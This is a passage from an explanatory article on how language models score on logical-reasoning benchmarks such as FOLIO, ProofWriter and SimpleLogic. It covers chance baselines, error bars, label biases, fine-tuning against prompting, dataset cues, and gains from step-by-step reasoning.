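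Two tasks are especially relevant to FOLIO's Unknown label because they test whether a model can tell what information a question needs and whether it has enough. The models scored at chance on both. If they couldn't tell when information was missing, they were unlikely to choose Unknown for the right reason.

For ProofWriter, Creswell and colleagues used the open-world version but left out the Unknown problems, so chance was 50%. The prompt listed the facts and rules and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "Based on the above, the statement 'Erin is not furry' is", which the model had to complete with "true" or "false". Accuracy fell as the reasoning depth increased. The models already had some trouble at depths 0 and 1, and struggled from depth 2 on. Creswell and colleagues attribute such failures to the number of steps and the presence of irrelevant facts, and ProofWriter problems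 have many of both.

#### Scoring and size

The scoring method greatly affects a model's score. Creswell and colleagues scored the same models in two ways on ten of the tasks, five of them from ProofWriter. In the multiple-choice method, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers and took the most probable one as its answer. In the generative method, the model wrote freely, and its first sentence had to match the correct answer exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation.

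| Gopher model | Multiple choice | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 57.31% | 2.94% |
| 280 billion parameters | 51.45% | 31.19% |

The 7-billion-parameter model went from the best score in the table to the worst. Its ability to reason was the same in both columns, so most of its failures in the second must be failures to write an answer in the expected form. The chance level is also far lower when a model writes freely. A low generative score is therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any few-shot score that depends on the model writing the right label.

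The first column is also surprising, because the smaller model beat one 40 times its size. Creswell and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers may have been more strongly biased toward what is usually true in the world, even when the story contradicted it. For instance, it might answer that sheep are afraid of wolves when in the story they are afraid of mice. The researchers add that this needs further investigation.

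Across all the multiple-choice tasks, the larger Gopher models did better than the smaller ones, but they gained much less on logic than on other language tasks. In 2022 this was a reason to doubt that increasing model size alone would solve the problem. The later rise in FOLIO scores doesn't settle whether it could, because OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4 and the models also differed in their training.

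### ProofWriter and PrOntoQA in 2023

The scores closest to chance come from the datasets with the simplest English. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, tested three OpenAI models on PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO, with one to five solved examples. Their main interest was in combining language models with solvers, but they needed direct answers for comparison:

| Dataset | Chance level | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-4 |
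|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50% | 47.40% | 51.80% | 77.40% |
| ProofWriter, depth up to 5 | 33.3% | 35.50% | 36.16% | 52.67% |
| FOLIO | 33.3% | 45.09% | 54.60% | 69.11% |

The clearest near-chance results are those of ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, where both models scored within three points of chance. Pan and colleagues balanced the labels in their sample of 600 ProofWriter problems, so the majority baseline is also 33.3%, and favouring one label could not raise or lower the expected score. Their PrOntoQA problems used invented categories, so world knowledge could not help.

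All three models did better on FOLIO than on ProofWriter, although FOLIO has harder sentences and more kinds of logic. One likely reason is that FOLIO's problems are shorter. Olausson and colleagues counted an average of 5.3 premises per problem in FOLIO and 18.8 in ProofWriter, where most premises are irrelevant to the question. FOLIO's stories also mostly agree with real-world facts, so a model's general knowledge can help.

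The FOLIO row shows how much such scores depend on the set-up. Pan and colleagues measured 45.1% for ChatGPT, and Han and colleagues measured 58.3% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same model under its technical name. This 13-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3's score on HybLogic and chance. The two groups used different prompts, different numbers of examples and probably different questions. Pan and colleagues write that they used the whole FOLIO test set of 204 examples, but 204 is the size of the validation set. OpenAI also updated the model from time to time.

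Depth mattered here too. Pan and colleagues drew 300 questions from each of ProofWriter's five sets, and found that direct-answer scores fell steeply from the shallow sets to the deep ones. Olausson and colleagues looked at each depth separately, with a chance level of one third throughout. With direct answering, the results were:

- StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, stayed close to chance at every depth, including depth 0, where the answer follows immediately from the premises.
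- GPT-3.5 was above chance at depth 0 and quickly dropped back from depth 1.
- GPT-4 did well on shallow problems and got worse as the depth increased.

StarCoder+ also did no better on FOLIO than a program that always gives the most common label. ProofWriter questions at depth 0 require no chaining of inferences, so StarCoder+ more likely failed them because it could not find the relevant sentence among the 19 or so in the story, or did not understand the task. The examples in the prompt may have been part of the problem, since Olausson and colleagues used the same eight FOLIO examples for ProofWriter, and FOLIO's stories are much shorter. GPT-3.5 passed at depth 0 with the same examples, so its results look more like a real limit on reasoning in several steps.

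All these scores are for models that had to give the label immediately. GPT-4 got 98.8% on the same PrOntoQA problems when it could write out its reasoning first. But when Saparov and He had several versions of GPT-3 write out their reasoning on PrOntoQA in 2022, only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It too fell to chance on five-step problems when the story listed the rules in the opposite order to the proof. With real categories, such as cats and mammals, its accuracy did not drop from three steps to five, because it could skip some steps by using facts about animals from its training.

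## How close to guessing were these scores?

GPT-3 scored 42.70% on HybLogic, about 9 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. But that score is based on only 115 questions, so luck alone can move it by several points. A tendency to answer True or the wording of the prompt can also affect it.

### Sampling error

The number 115 comes from fine-tuned RoBERTa's scores. Han and colleagues report 60.71% on WikiLogic and 63.48% on HybLogic, which fit 68 correct answers out of 112 and 73 out of 115. The combined total, 141 out of 227, matches RoBERTa's overall score of 62.11%.

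Another 115 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. We want to know the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the test score is an estimate of it.

Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model can answer a fraction p of the pool, the result on one random question has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the accuracy on the pool:

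SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for GPT-3's accuracy on HybLogic is √(0.427 × 0.573/115), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, and intervals built this way should contain the true accuracy in 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from about 34% to 52%, which only just excludes the 33.3% expected from guessing.

We can also ask how often a guesser would do this well. For a guesser p is 1/3, so the standard error on 115 questions is 4.4 points:

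| Model on HybLogic | Score | Standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 42.70% | 2.1 |
| Codex | 48.35% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 53.10% | 4.5 |

Someone guessing at random would score as well as GPT-3 about once in 40 tests, and as well as GPT-4 about once in 100,000. The phrase "slightly better than random" therefore doesn't fit Codex either.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but FOLIO's are not. HybLogic has 682 conclusions about 183 stories, so the 115 test conclusions probably come from about 31 stories. A model that misreads one premise may get every conclusion about that story wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for each pair of questions from the same group. The term is positive when the model gets both right or both wrong.

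How much clustering questions by passage increases the standard error depends on the test. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic's models on three other benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has three or four. HybLogic also has three or four conclusions per story. If its standard error grew by the same 10%, GPT-3's interval would run from about 33% to 53% and would no longer exclude chance.

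GPT-3's score is an average over five sets of examples, which evens out some of the luck in individual answers and so narrows the interval. In Miller's worked example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question five times would shrink the standard error by about a third. Calculating the exact interval would require GPT-3's result on each question, not just the totals.

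Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the simple interval is too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that is more reliable for small samples. For GPT-3 on HybLogic, the Wilson interval is 34.0% to 51.8%, close to the simple interval. The choice of formula matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%.

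Small gaps between models or methods need the same caution. Olausson and colleagues got 75.3% from GPT-4 with chain of thought and 72.5% when a solver did the inference, a gap of about five questions out of 182. They applied McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, and got p = 0.58. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur more than half the time. In a public comparison of several models, re-analysed in *evalci* (2026), a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

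### The majority baseline on HybLogic

A program that always answers True gets 38.5% on the FOLIO test set, so a model doesn't need a high score to beat guessing. Han and colleagues don't break down the labels of the 115 HybLogic test conclusions, so the corresponding figure for HybLogic alone is missing. But they do report 243 True, 239 False and 200 Unknown conclusions for HybLogic as a whole, where always answering True would get 35.6%.

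The 35.6% figure is only a rough guide to the test questions, because the mix of answers can differ by several points between parts of the dataset. Unknown conclusions, for example, make up 33% of the full dataset but 27% of the test set. Still, 35.6% lies inside GPT-3's interval, so this evidence can't distinguish GPT-3's HybLogic score from that of a program that prints "True" every time.

The label mix also explains a little of the gap between the two halves of FOLIO. In WikiLogic, 41% of conclusions are True, which helps a model that tends to answer True. Codex was right on about 86% of True conclusions and 37% of the others. If those rates were the same in both halves, it would score two to three points higher on WikiLogic. It actually scored 16 points higher (64.29% against 48.35%), so most of the gap must have other causes.

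### Correcting for lucky guesses

A score of 42.7% sounds as if the model can solve almost half of the problems. But a model that can't solve any still gets a third right, and there is a standard way to correct for this. Suppose the model truly solves a share s of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. It then gets all of the first group right and a third of the second:

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/3

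Solving for s gives

s = (accuracy − 1/3)/(2/3)

On a scale where guessing scores 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-3's 42.7% on HybLogic becomes 14%, GPT-4's 53.1% becomes 30%, and GPT-4's 64.2% on the whole test set becomes 46%. The conversion divides by 2/3, which also widens the margin of error by half, so the interval around GPT-3's 14% runs from roughly 0% to 28%.

The formula assumes that a model either solves a problem or picks a label at random. Real models choose some labels more often than others and make systematic mistakes, so I would not read these numbers as the share of problems the model can reason through.

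Here are two invented models, each tested on 90 conclusions, 30 for each label. The table shows how often each model gave each answer.

| Official label | Model A: True | Model A: False | Model A: Unknown | Model B: True | Model B: False | Model B: Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 24 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 24 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Unknown | 24 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Both models get 30 out of 90 right, which is exactly chance, so s is zero for both. Model A's answers favor True regardless of the stories. Model B sorts the conclusions perfectly into three groups but swaps the labels of two. No real model is as extreme as Model B, but GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and then answered False.

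Tables like this are called confusion matrices. Averaging the accuracies for the three labels would partly fix the problem, because a fixed preference among labels would then always score 33.3%, whatever the label mix. But showing that Model B wasn't guessing would still require the whole matrix.

### Label preferences in real models

*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) includes confusion matrices for 16 models on FOLIO, with about 5,000 answers from most of them. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a label. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, comes close to being Model A:

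| Official label | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| False | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| Uncertain | 76% | 16% | 8% |

The three rows of the matrix are nearly the same, so the model's answer depended very little on the correct label. Its overall score was 36%. Without the matrix, a reader could mistake it for a model that solves 4% of the problems and guesses evenly on the rest.

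GPT-3.5 scored 56% in the same experiment, well above chance. It got 78% of the True conclusions right and 62% of the False ones, but only 27% of the Uncertain ones, which is worse than guessing. Its wrong answers on those were split almost evenly between True and False. So its main trouble was not a love of True but a reluctance to leave a question open. GPT-4o got 59% of the Uncertain conclusions right, and when it missed one, it chose False more often than True. (On very long problems, some newer models lean the other way, towards "unprovable".)

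An average score can hide a total failure on one label, and it can make one recurring error look like a general weakness.

### What people score

In the final version of the FOLIO paper, people trained in logic scored 95.98% and untrained students scored 61.82%. By the formula above, the students solved 43% of the problems and guessed the rest.

The students can probably reason about the other 57% too. Some of their mistakes were probably faulty inferences, since long chains with several negations are hard to keep in mind. Others may have come from reading the sentences as people normally do, as in the moth story. The total score doesn't show how many mistakes were of each kind. But if untrained people lose a third or more of the marks, a model can lose as many without lacking the ability to reason.

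This argument has limits. The students still scored 28 points above chance, and their score is for FOLIO as a whole, where GPT-3 got about 52%. Their score doesn't show that people would do as badly as GPT-3 on HybLogic, or that someone who reasons well could score at chance. People who know the task's rules matched the official labels on 95.98% of the questions, so ambiguous stories can't be the main reason for GPT-3's low score.

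### Prompt wording and examples

If part of the difficulty is knowing the task's rules, explaining them should help. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, tested something close to this on much newer models. They ran a model five times on 100 FOLIO training questions, then had GPT-4.1 sort its mistakes into categories and write advice about the most common ones, such as confusing False with Uncertain. They added this advice to a prompt that otherwise just asked the model to think step by step.

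On 203 validation questions, the advice raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 75.1% to 81.3% (13 more correct answers) and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 75.6% to 82.5% (14 more). In a separate experiment, advice on only three kinds of mistake raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 72.5% to 78.4%. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because Singh and colleagues took the mistakes from the same questions they then used for scoring.

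The margins of error in this study are under one point because each prompt had 16 runs. They cover variation between runs, but not the choice of questions. With 203 questions and a score near 75%, that choice alone adds about 6 points of uncertainty in either direction. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the scores themselves, since both prompts were tested on the same questions.

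Solved examples can also convey the rules. Han and colleagues varied the number of examples in the prompt and found that the first two produced the largest gain. This is consistent with the examples mostly showing what the task is and how to answer, although two examples could also teach a little logic. They report only the average over five random sets of examples, so readers can't tell how much the score depends on which set is used. Scores can also differ widely between research groups, as with the 13-point gap between the two measurements of ChatGPT.

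### Reading the answer

A model's score also depends on whether the scoring program can read its answers. The program could not read about 10% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers, and the model's 36% score counts these as wrong. Of the readable answers, 40% were correct. That still isn't evidence of reasoning, because always answering True would have got 39% of the same questions right.

In other cases, the scoring method explains almost all of a near-chance result. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts on six benchmarks, which did not include FOLIO. Their clearest example comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions, on which Google's Gemma-2 scored anywhere from 25% (chance) to 90% depending on the prompt.

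Those scores came from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. Hua and colleagues then let the model write its answer freely and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one. The standard deviation across the 12 prompts fell from 28 points to half a point, and Gemma-2 now averaged 90%, so the first method had understated how many questions it could answer.

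Hua and colleagues conclude that much apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from faulty scoring. Careful scoring rules can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, their scoring program recognized different ways of writing the same answer, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

Wording may have mattered more in 2022. Hua and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 that had extensive training in following instructions, while OPT-13B, which scored below chance on FOLIO, had no such training.

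## Why did small fine-tuned models keep up with far larger prompted ones?

The most likely reason is that the small models learned from about 1,000 labelled FOLIO examples, while the large ones saw only eight. It is less clear how much of what the small models learned was logic, because training on those examples can also teach a model the dataset's conventions, recurring templates, and statistical patterns that happen to correlate with the right label.

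### Training a classifier on FOLIO

Han and colleagues fine-tuned five models on FOLIO and tested them on new stories:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 110 million | 56.8% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 340 million | 62.1% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 783 million | 65.9% |

LLaMA-70B has about 200 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, but it scored 18 points lower with eight examples in its prompt. Flan-T5-Large, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, beat GPT-4's 64.2% by only about four questions out of 226.

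BERT and RoBERTa do not write text. They take in the story and the conclusion all at once and represent each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates every vector using information from the others. A special marker stands at the start of the input, and by the last layer its vector can summarize everything that follows. In the usual design, a small added network, the classifier, turns this one vector into three numbers, z_T, z_F and z_U, one for each label. A standard formula converts them into probabilities:

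p(True) = e^(z_T) / (e^(z_T) + e^(z_F) + e^(z_U))

The formulas for False and Unknown have the same form, and the model's answer is the label with the highest probability.

During training, each example gets a penalty of −log p(correct label). The penalty is 1.10 if the model gives every label a probability of one third, and close to 0 if the model is nearly certain of the right one. The training program then slightly adjusts all the weights, in both BERT and the classifier, to lower the penalty. For RoBERTa-large, Han and colleagues went through the training set 75 times in batches of 64 examples, making about 1,200 adjustments.

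A classifier always returns one of the three labels, so the scoring program can read every answer. But the classifier cannot write out its reasoning, so it must do any inference within a fixed number of layers.

Fine-tuning helped most with the labels that prompted models tended to miss. RoBERTa-large got 54% of the False and Unknown conclusions right, compared with 37% for Codex. Its overall score implies that it got about 75% of the True ones right, compared with about 86% for Codex. RoBERTa-large therefore got roughly 24 more False and Unknown conclusions right than Codex did, and about ten fewer True ones. Some of this gain could come simply from learning what FOLIO means by Unknown and how often each label occurs.

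### Why HybLogic suited the fine-tuned model

RoBERTa-large scored 63.48% on HybLogic, the half of FOLIO that annotators wrote from logical templates. That was 21 points above GPT-3 and 10 above GPT-4. The lead over GPT-3 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. On WikiLogic, the freely written half, RoBERTa-large scored 60.71%, which was 15 points below GPT-4 and about one point, or a single question, below GPT-3.

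Han and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned some of the templates' logical patterns during training. In the template behind the story about James and his lunch, for example, one conclusion, "a is an S", is Unknown whatever nouns the annotator puts in. A model that identifies the template and which of its conclusions is being tested can give the right label without drawing any inference.

Small fine-tuned models could have kept up by recognizing templates, since the same template may appear in both the training set and the test set. But recognizing a template under new nouns requires picking out the logical structure of six or seven sentences, so it is more than memorizing words.

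Training on long arguments could also explain the result. Unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, RoBERTa did only slightly worse on conclusions that need four to seven premises than on those that need up to three. Han and colleagues think this training may help a model with equally long arguments in the test. Both explanations fit the scores, but a test on templates that never appear in the training set would help distinguish them.

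### A thousand examples against eight

Comparing a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a prompted GPT-3 is an unfair test of reasoning ability. A fairer test would fine-tune both models on the same thousand examples, or give both only eight. With eight, RoBERTa-large would almost certainly score close to chance, because its classifier starts with random weights and has to learn even which output stands for True.

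A prompted score mostly reflects what a model could already do before it saw FOLIO, while a fine-tuned score reflects how much a model can learn from a thousand FOLIO items. A fine-tuned model can score higher even if it reasons worse, because it can learn patterns specific to the dataset. The eight examples in a prompt are too few to reveal most such patterns. For instance, if 60% of long stories were labeled True, a model could hardly tell from eight of them.

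After training, RoBERTa scored well above chance on HybLogic, though it is much smaller than GPT-3, so HybLogic is not simply too hard for language models. This does not show that GPT-3 lacked an ability that RoBERTa had.

### Near-perfect scores on template English

Fine-tuned models scored far higher when they had more training data and simpler English. Clark and colleagues gave RoBERTa-large extra training on school reading-comprehension questions, then trained it on RuleTaker, their dataset of random facts and rules. They trained five versions, each on questions up to a different reasoning depth, and tested all five on true/false questions of depth 0 to 5, where chance was 50%.

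| Greatest depth in training | All test questions | Depth-5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 63.5% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The model in the first row scored 11.2%, far worse than guessing. In its training data, a plain fact was True only if the story stated it outright, so the model learned to answer False to everything else. Most of the deep questions are about facts that follow from the story without being stated in it, so the model wrongly answers False.

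The fourth row is the best evidence that fine-tuning can teach a general procedure. That model was trained on questions no deeper than 3, and it got 97.6% of the depth-5 questions right.

Other tests gave weaker results. When Clark and colleagues used stories that crowdworkers had reworded, the model trained to depth 5 scored 66.6% overall and only 25.4% at depth 4. A model also trained on reworded stories scored 98.8%. For provable statements, Clark and colleagues also deleted one sentence that every proof needed. This changes the right answer from True to False, but the model changed its answer only 81% of the time. In the other cases, it must have been relying on something other than a complete proof.

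To check that the questions were not trivial, they also trained a much simpler model that matches words in the statement with words in the story and ignores their order. Its low scores support that, but it still got 64.1% on the deepest dataset, 14 points above chance, so the words alone contain some information about the answer.

Tafjord and colleagues, who made ProofWriter, trained a model to write a proof along with its answer. Their model was T5-11B, which at 11 billion parameters is not small. On RuleTaker's deepest set, it got 99.2% of the answers and 96.2% of the proofs right. For depth-5 questions the figures were 99.3% and 86.4%. An earlier system, PRover, also answered 99.3% of the depth-5 questions correctly, but only 65.1% of its proofs were right. Two systems with identical accuracy on the answers were therefore 21 points apart on the proofs. (The scoring was strict, and a proof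 with one wrong step counted as zero.)

Fine-tuned models did less well on LogicNLI, which has more kinds of logic and a fourth label. Tian and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, XLNet, for accuracy, robustness, generalization and interpretability, and reported weaknesses in the models' first-order reasoning.

### SimpleLogic: enough capacity to reason

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a score of 99% on new questions proves that a model has learned the task. They used a kind of problem so restricted that neither language nor world knowledge could interfere.

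In the SimpleLogic problem space, every story is about one person, Alice, and consists of facts ("Alice is shiny") and rules ("If shiny, then tame"). A rule has one to three conditions, all of which must hold, and one conclusion. Neither facts nor rules contain "not" or "or". The question is whether a given adjective applies to Alice. The label is True if the facts and rules prove that it does and False otherwise, which is a closed-world reading.

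Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives out of a list of 150, has up to four rules per adjective, and takes zero to six steps to solve. In one problem, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the question is whether she is dull. The proof takes three steps: shiny people are tame, tame people are friendly, and friendly people are dull. The hard part is finding these three rules among more than 60.

Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT is powerful enough for such problems. Their theorem states that for a BERT with n layers, there is a setting of the weights that solves every SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps. They proved it by constructing the weights:

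1. The first layer rewrites each rule as a vector with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, a dummy condition that is always true fills each empty slot. Each adjective has its own numerical signature, and each slot also holds a truth value. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all dummies.
2. In each later layer, every condition finds the conclusions with the same signature and copies their truth value. The result is between 0.8 and 1 if one of those conclusions has already been proved, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.
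3. The same layer then adds up the three conditions of each rule. If all three are true, the sum is at least 2.4. If even one is not, the sum is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. A simple function sets the conclusion to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.
4. The last layer passes the truth value of the statement in question to the output.

Each pass through steps 2 and 3 applies every usable rule once, so the model moves one step further along all chains at once. BERT-base has 12 layers, and the version that Zhang and colleagues built by hand solved every problem of up to ten steps. A trained BERT that fails on a six-step problem therefore has enough layers to solve it. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them.

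### The same problems, sampled in two ways

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on random problems sampled in two ways. They did not sample uniformly from all possible problems, because over 99.99% of those have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

The rules-first method randomly picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out whether the statement follows. The labels-first method randomly assigns which adjectives are true of Alice, and then adds facts and rules that agree with that assignment. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce some kinds more often than others.

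Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 for every depth, and trained one BERT-base on each set. Chance is 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
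| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Each model was nearly perfect on problems from its own source. The rules-first model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 57.3% when the problems came from the other source. The labels-first model did even worse on shallow problems from the source it wasn't trained on, scoring 53.0% at depth 2. The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them would have done equally well on both.

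Training BERT on a mixture of the two sets did not solve the problem. The model scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but its six-step score dropped to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed the labels-first method slightly so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This seems right for the labels-first model, which failed a third of the one-step problems from the other source. But the conclusion is too sweeping for the rules-first model, which solved 96.0% of the three-step problems from the unfamiliar source. That score would be surprising if the model had learned only superficial patterns. It had more likely learned to follow a few steps and relied on patterns for longer problems.

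### How the number of rules gives away the answer

One such pattern is the number of rules in the story. In the rules-first set, half of the statements are true when a story has 38 rules, but 92.7% are true when it has 80. A model can therefore do well on long stories by always answering True.

This pattern follows from the logic rather than from one dataset. In SimpleLogic, as in first-order logic, an extra rule can never invalidate a proof, but it may make a new statement provable. With everything else equal, stories with more rules or more facts therefore have more true statements. Rules with more conditions have the opposite effect because they apply less often.

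The exact relation between these numbers and the label depends on how the problems are sampled, so a model that has learned the relation from one set will go wrong on one sampled differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue. They made a balanced version of the rules-first set, in which half the statements were true at each number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems, the original model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced test set, so it had been using the cue. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on labels-first problems, up from 57.3%. Removing this cue made the model reason better, or at least more generally, but 68.1% is still far from 95%.

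Removing more cues quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a fraction q of the problems with some feature are True, with q above one half. To balance them, one can keep all the False ones, a fraction 1 − q, and an equal number of True ones. That keeps 2(1 − q) of the problems, so to end up with as many as before, one has to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − q))

times as many. Among stories with 15 facts, 90.8% of the statements are true, and k is about 5.5. Among those that also have a certain average rule length, 97.5% are true, and k is 20. Adding the condition that the story has 58 rules brings the share to 99.1% and k to 55.6. Each cue makes the others stronger, and nobody can list all of them.

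Clark and colleagues used an easier method to remove some cues from RuleTaker. They asked equal numbers of True and False questions about each story, so neither the number of rules nor any other property of the story alone can predict the label. But this leaves cues that involve both the story and the question. For example, if five rules end in "then dull" and only one ends in "then shiny", "Alice is dull" is more likely to be True than "Alice is shiny". The main point of the argument therefore still holds, although this method removes all three of the cues that Zhang and colleagues give as examples: the number of facts, the number of rules and the length of the rules.

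### A similar pattern in FOLIO

FOLIO's stories are far more varied than SimpleLogic's, but their labels also follow a simple pattern. Han and colleagues report how many premises each conclusion needs, separately for each label. In WikiLogic, only 9% of the conclusions that need one or two premises are Unknown, compared with 77% of those that need four or more. (No premises prove an Unknown conclusion, so for these the count must mean something looser, such as how many premises are relevant.)

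A program that used only this number and always chose the most common label for it would get 63% of WikiLogic's conclusions right, slightly more than GPT-3 or RoBERTa-large got on the WikiLogic part of the test set. On HybLogic, the same method would get 37%, hardly better than guessing.

A model is not given this number, so in practice its expected score from the cue is below 63%. But it could estimate the number roughly, because a conclusion that closely resembles one of the premises probably requires few premises and is therefore probably not Unknown. Nobody has shown that RoBERTa or GPT-3 did this. Still, the pattern makes a score of about 60% on WikiLogic weaker evidence of reasoning than its distance from 33.3% suggests.

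### Do today's models have the same problem?

Zhang and colleagues write that their conclusions extend to other neural models, and parts of their argument do apply to the models of 2026. Longer lists of premises still make more statements provable, so the data still contain cues to the label. Any training that rewards only the right label also rewards using those cues. This includes reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer, because a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a valid proof.

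Other parts of the BERT result apply less well to current models. BERT had to reach its answer within 12 layers, while current models can write out intermediate conclusions and build on them. BERT also learned SimpleLogic from one or two random generators, and a cue that works for one generator may fail for another. A model trained on mathematics, program code and many kinds of puzzle gains less from any single cue and more from a method that works on all of them. The mixed training set failed, which is a reason not to rely too much on this argument, but that set had only two sources.

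A model that has not trained on a dataset also can't use most of the cues specific to that dataset's test set. If the test items were not in its training data, a high score from such a model is therefore better evidence of reasoning than the same score from a fine-tuned one. The natural way to check a fine-tuned model is to train it on one dataset and test it on another.

### PROOF-R1: trained on ProverQA, tested on FOLIO

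In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues ran this kind of test in September 2026. They used PROOF-R1, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards individual proof steps as well as the final answer, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on problems from ProverQA.

The model has to write its proof as a list of steps. Each step names the premises or earlier steps it uses, the formula it derives, and the inference rule. A solver then checks whether the named premises entail the formula. A badly formed step scores 0, an invalid step scores 0.1, a valid step that names the wrong rule or makes no progress scores 0.3, and a fully correct step scores 1. A correct final answer adds credit only to the steps it depends on. A model that guesses the label from the number of premises therefore gains little.

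For comparison, Zhang, Mao and colleagues also trained the same model by ordinary fine-tuning on correct ProverQA proofs. The results on two datasets that neither version had trained on were:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.67% | 48.67% |
| After fine-tuning on proofs | 58.17% | 50.22% |
| After PROOF-R1 | 62.75% | 67.33% |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped on FOLIO but hardly at all on ProofWriter, while PROOF-R1 helped on both. One would expect this if checking the steps made the model learn something more general than the patterns in ProverQA.

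The FOLIO result, however, comes from only 51 problems with three answers to each, so the rise from 49.67% to 62.75% is 20 more correct answers out of 153. The prompt also included the official formulas, so the model did not have to translate the English. The share of logically valid steps in its FOLIO proofs barely changed, from 68.97% to 69.30%, so about three in ten steps still did not follow. The share of steps that were also correct applications of the rule they named rose from 15.04% to 28.47%.

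RoBERTa-large reached 62.1% in 2022, close to the Qwen model's 62.75%, with a twentieth of the parameters. Unlike the Qwen model, it had been trained on FOLIO itself, with the dataset's templates and conventions, so the similar scores do not imply a lack of progress.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a newer model of almost the same size that can reason at length before it answers. It scored 88.89% on the same FOLIO problems before training on ProverQA and 90.85% after PROOF-R1, or three more correct answers. Fine-tuning on proofs lowered its score to 85.62%. On ProverQA, Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 350.

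## How much do scores rise when a model may reason before it answers?

GPT-4 gained about five points on FOLIO by writing out its reasoning before it answered. On newer, longer problems, GPT-5.4 gained 37 points when it could reason at length. A model's low score when it has to answer quickly can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it does when it can reason longer.

### GPT-4 on FOLIO

In the final version of the FOLIO paper, Han and colleagues compare four ways of getting an answer from GPT-4:

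| Method | Accuracy on FOLIO | Correct answers out of 226 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 64.2% | 145 |
| Chain of thought | 68.9% | 156 |
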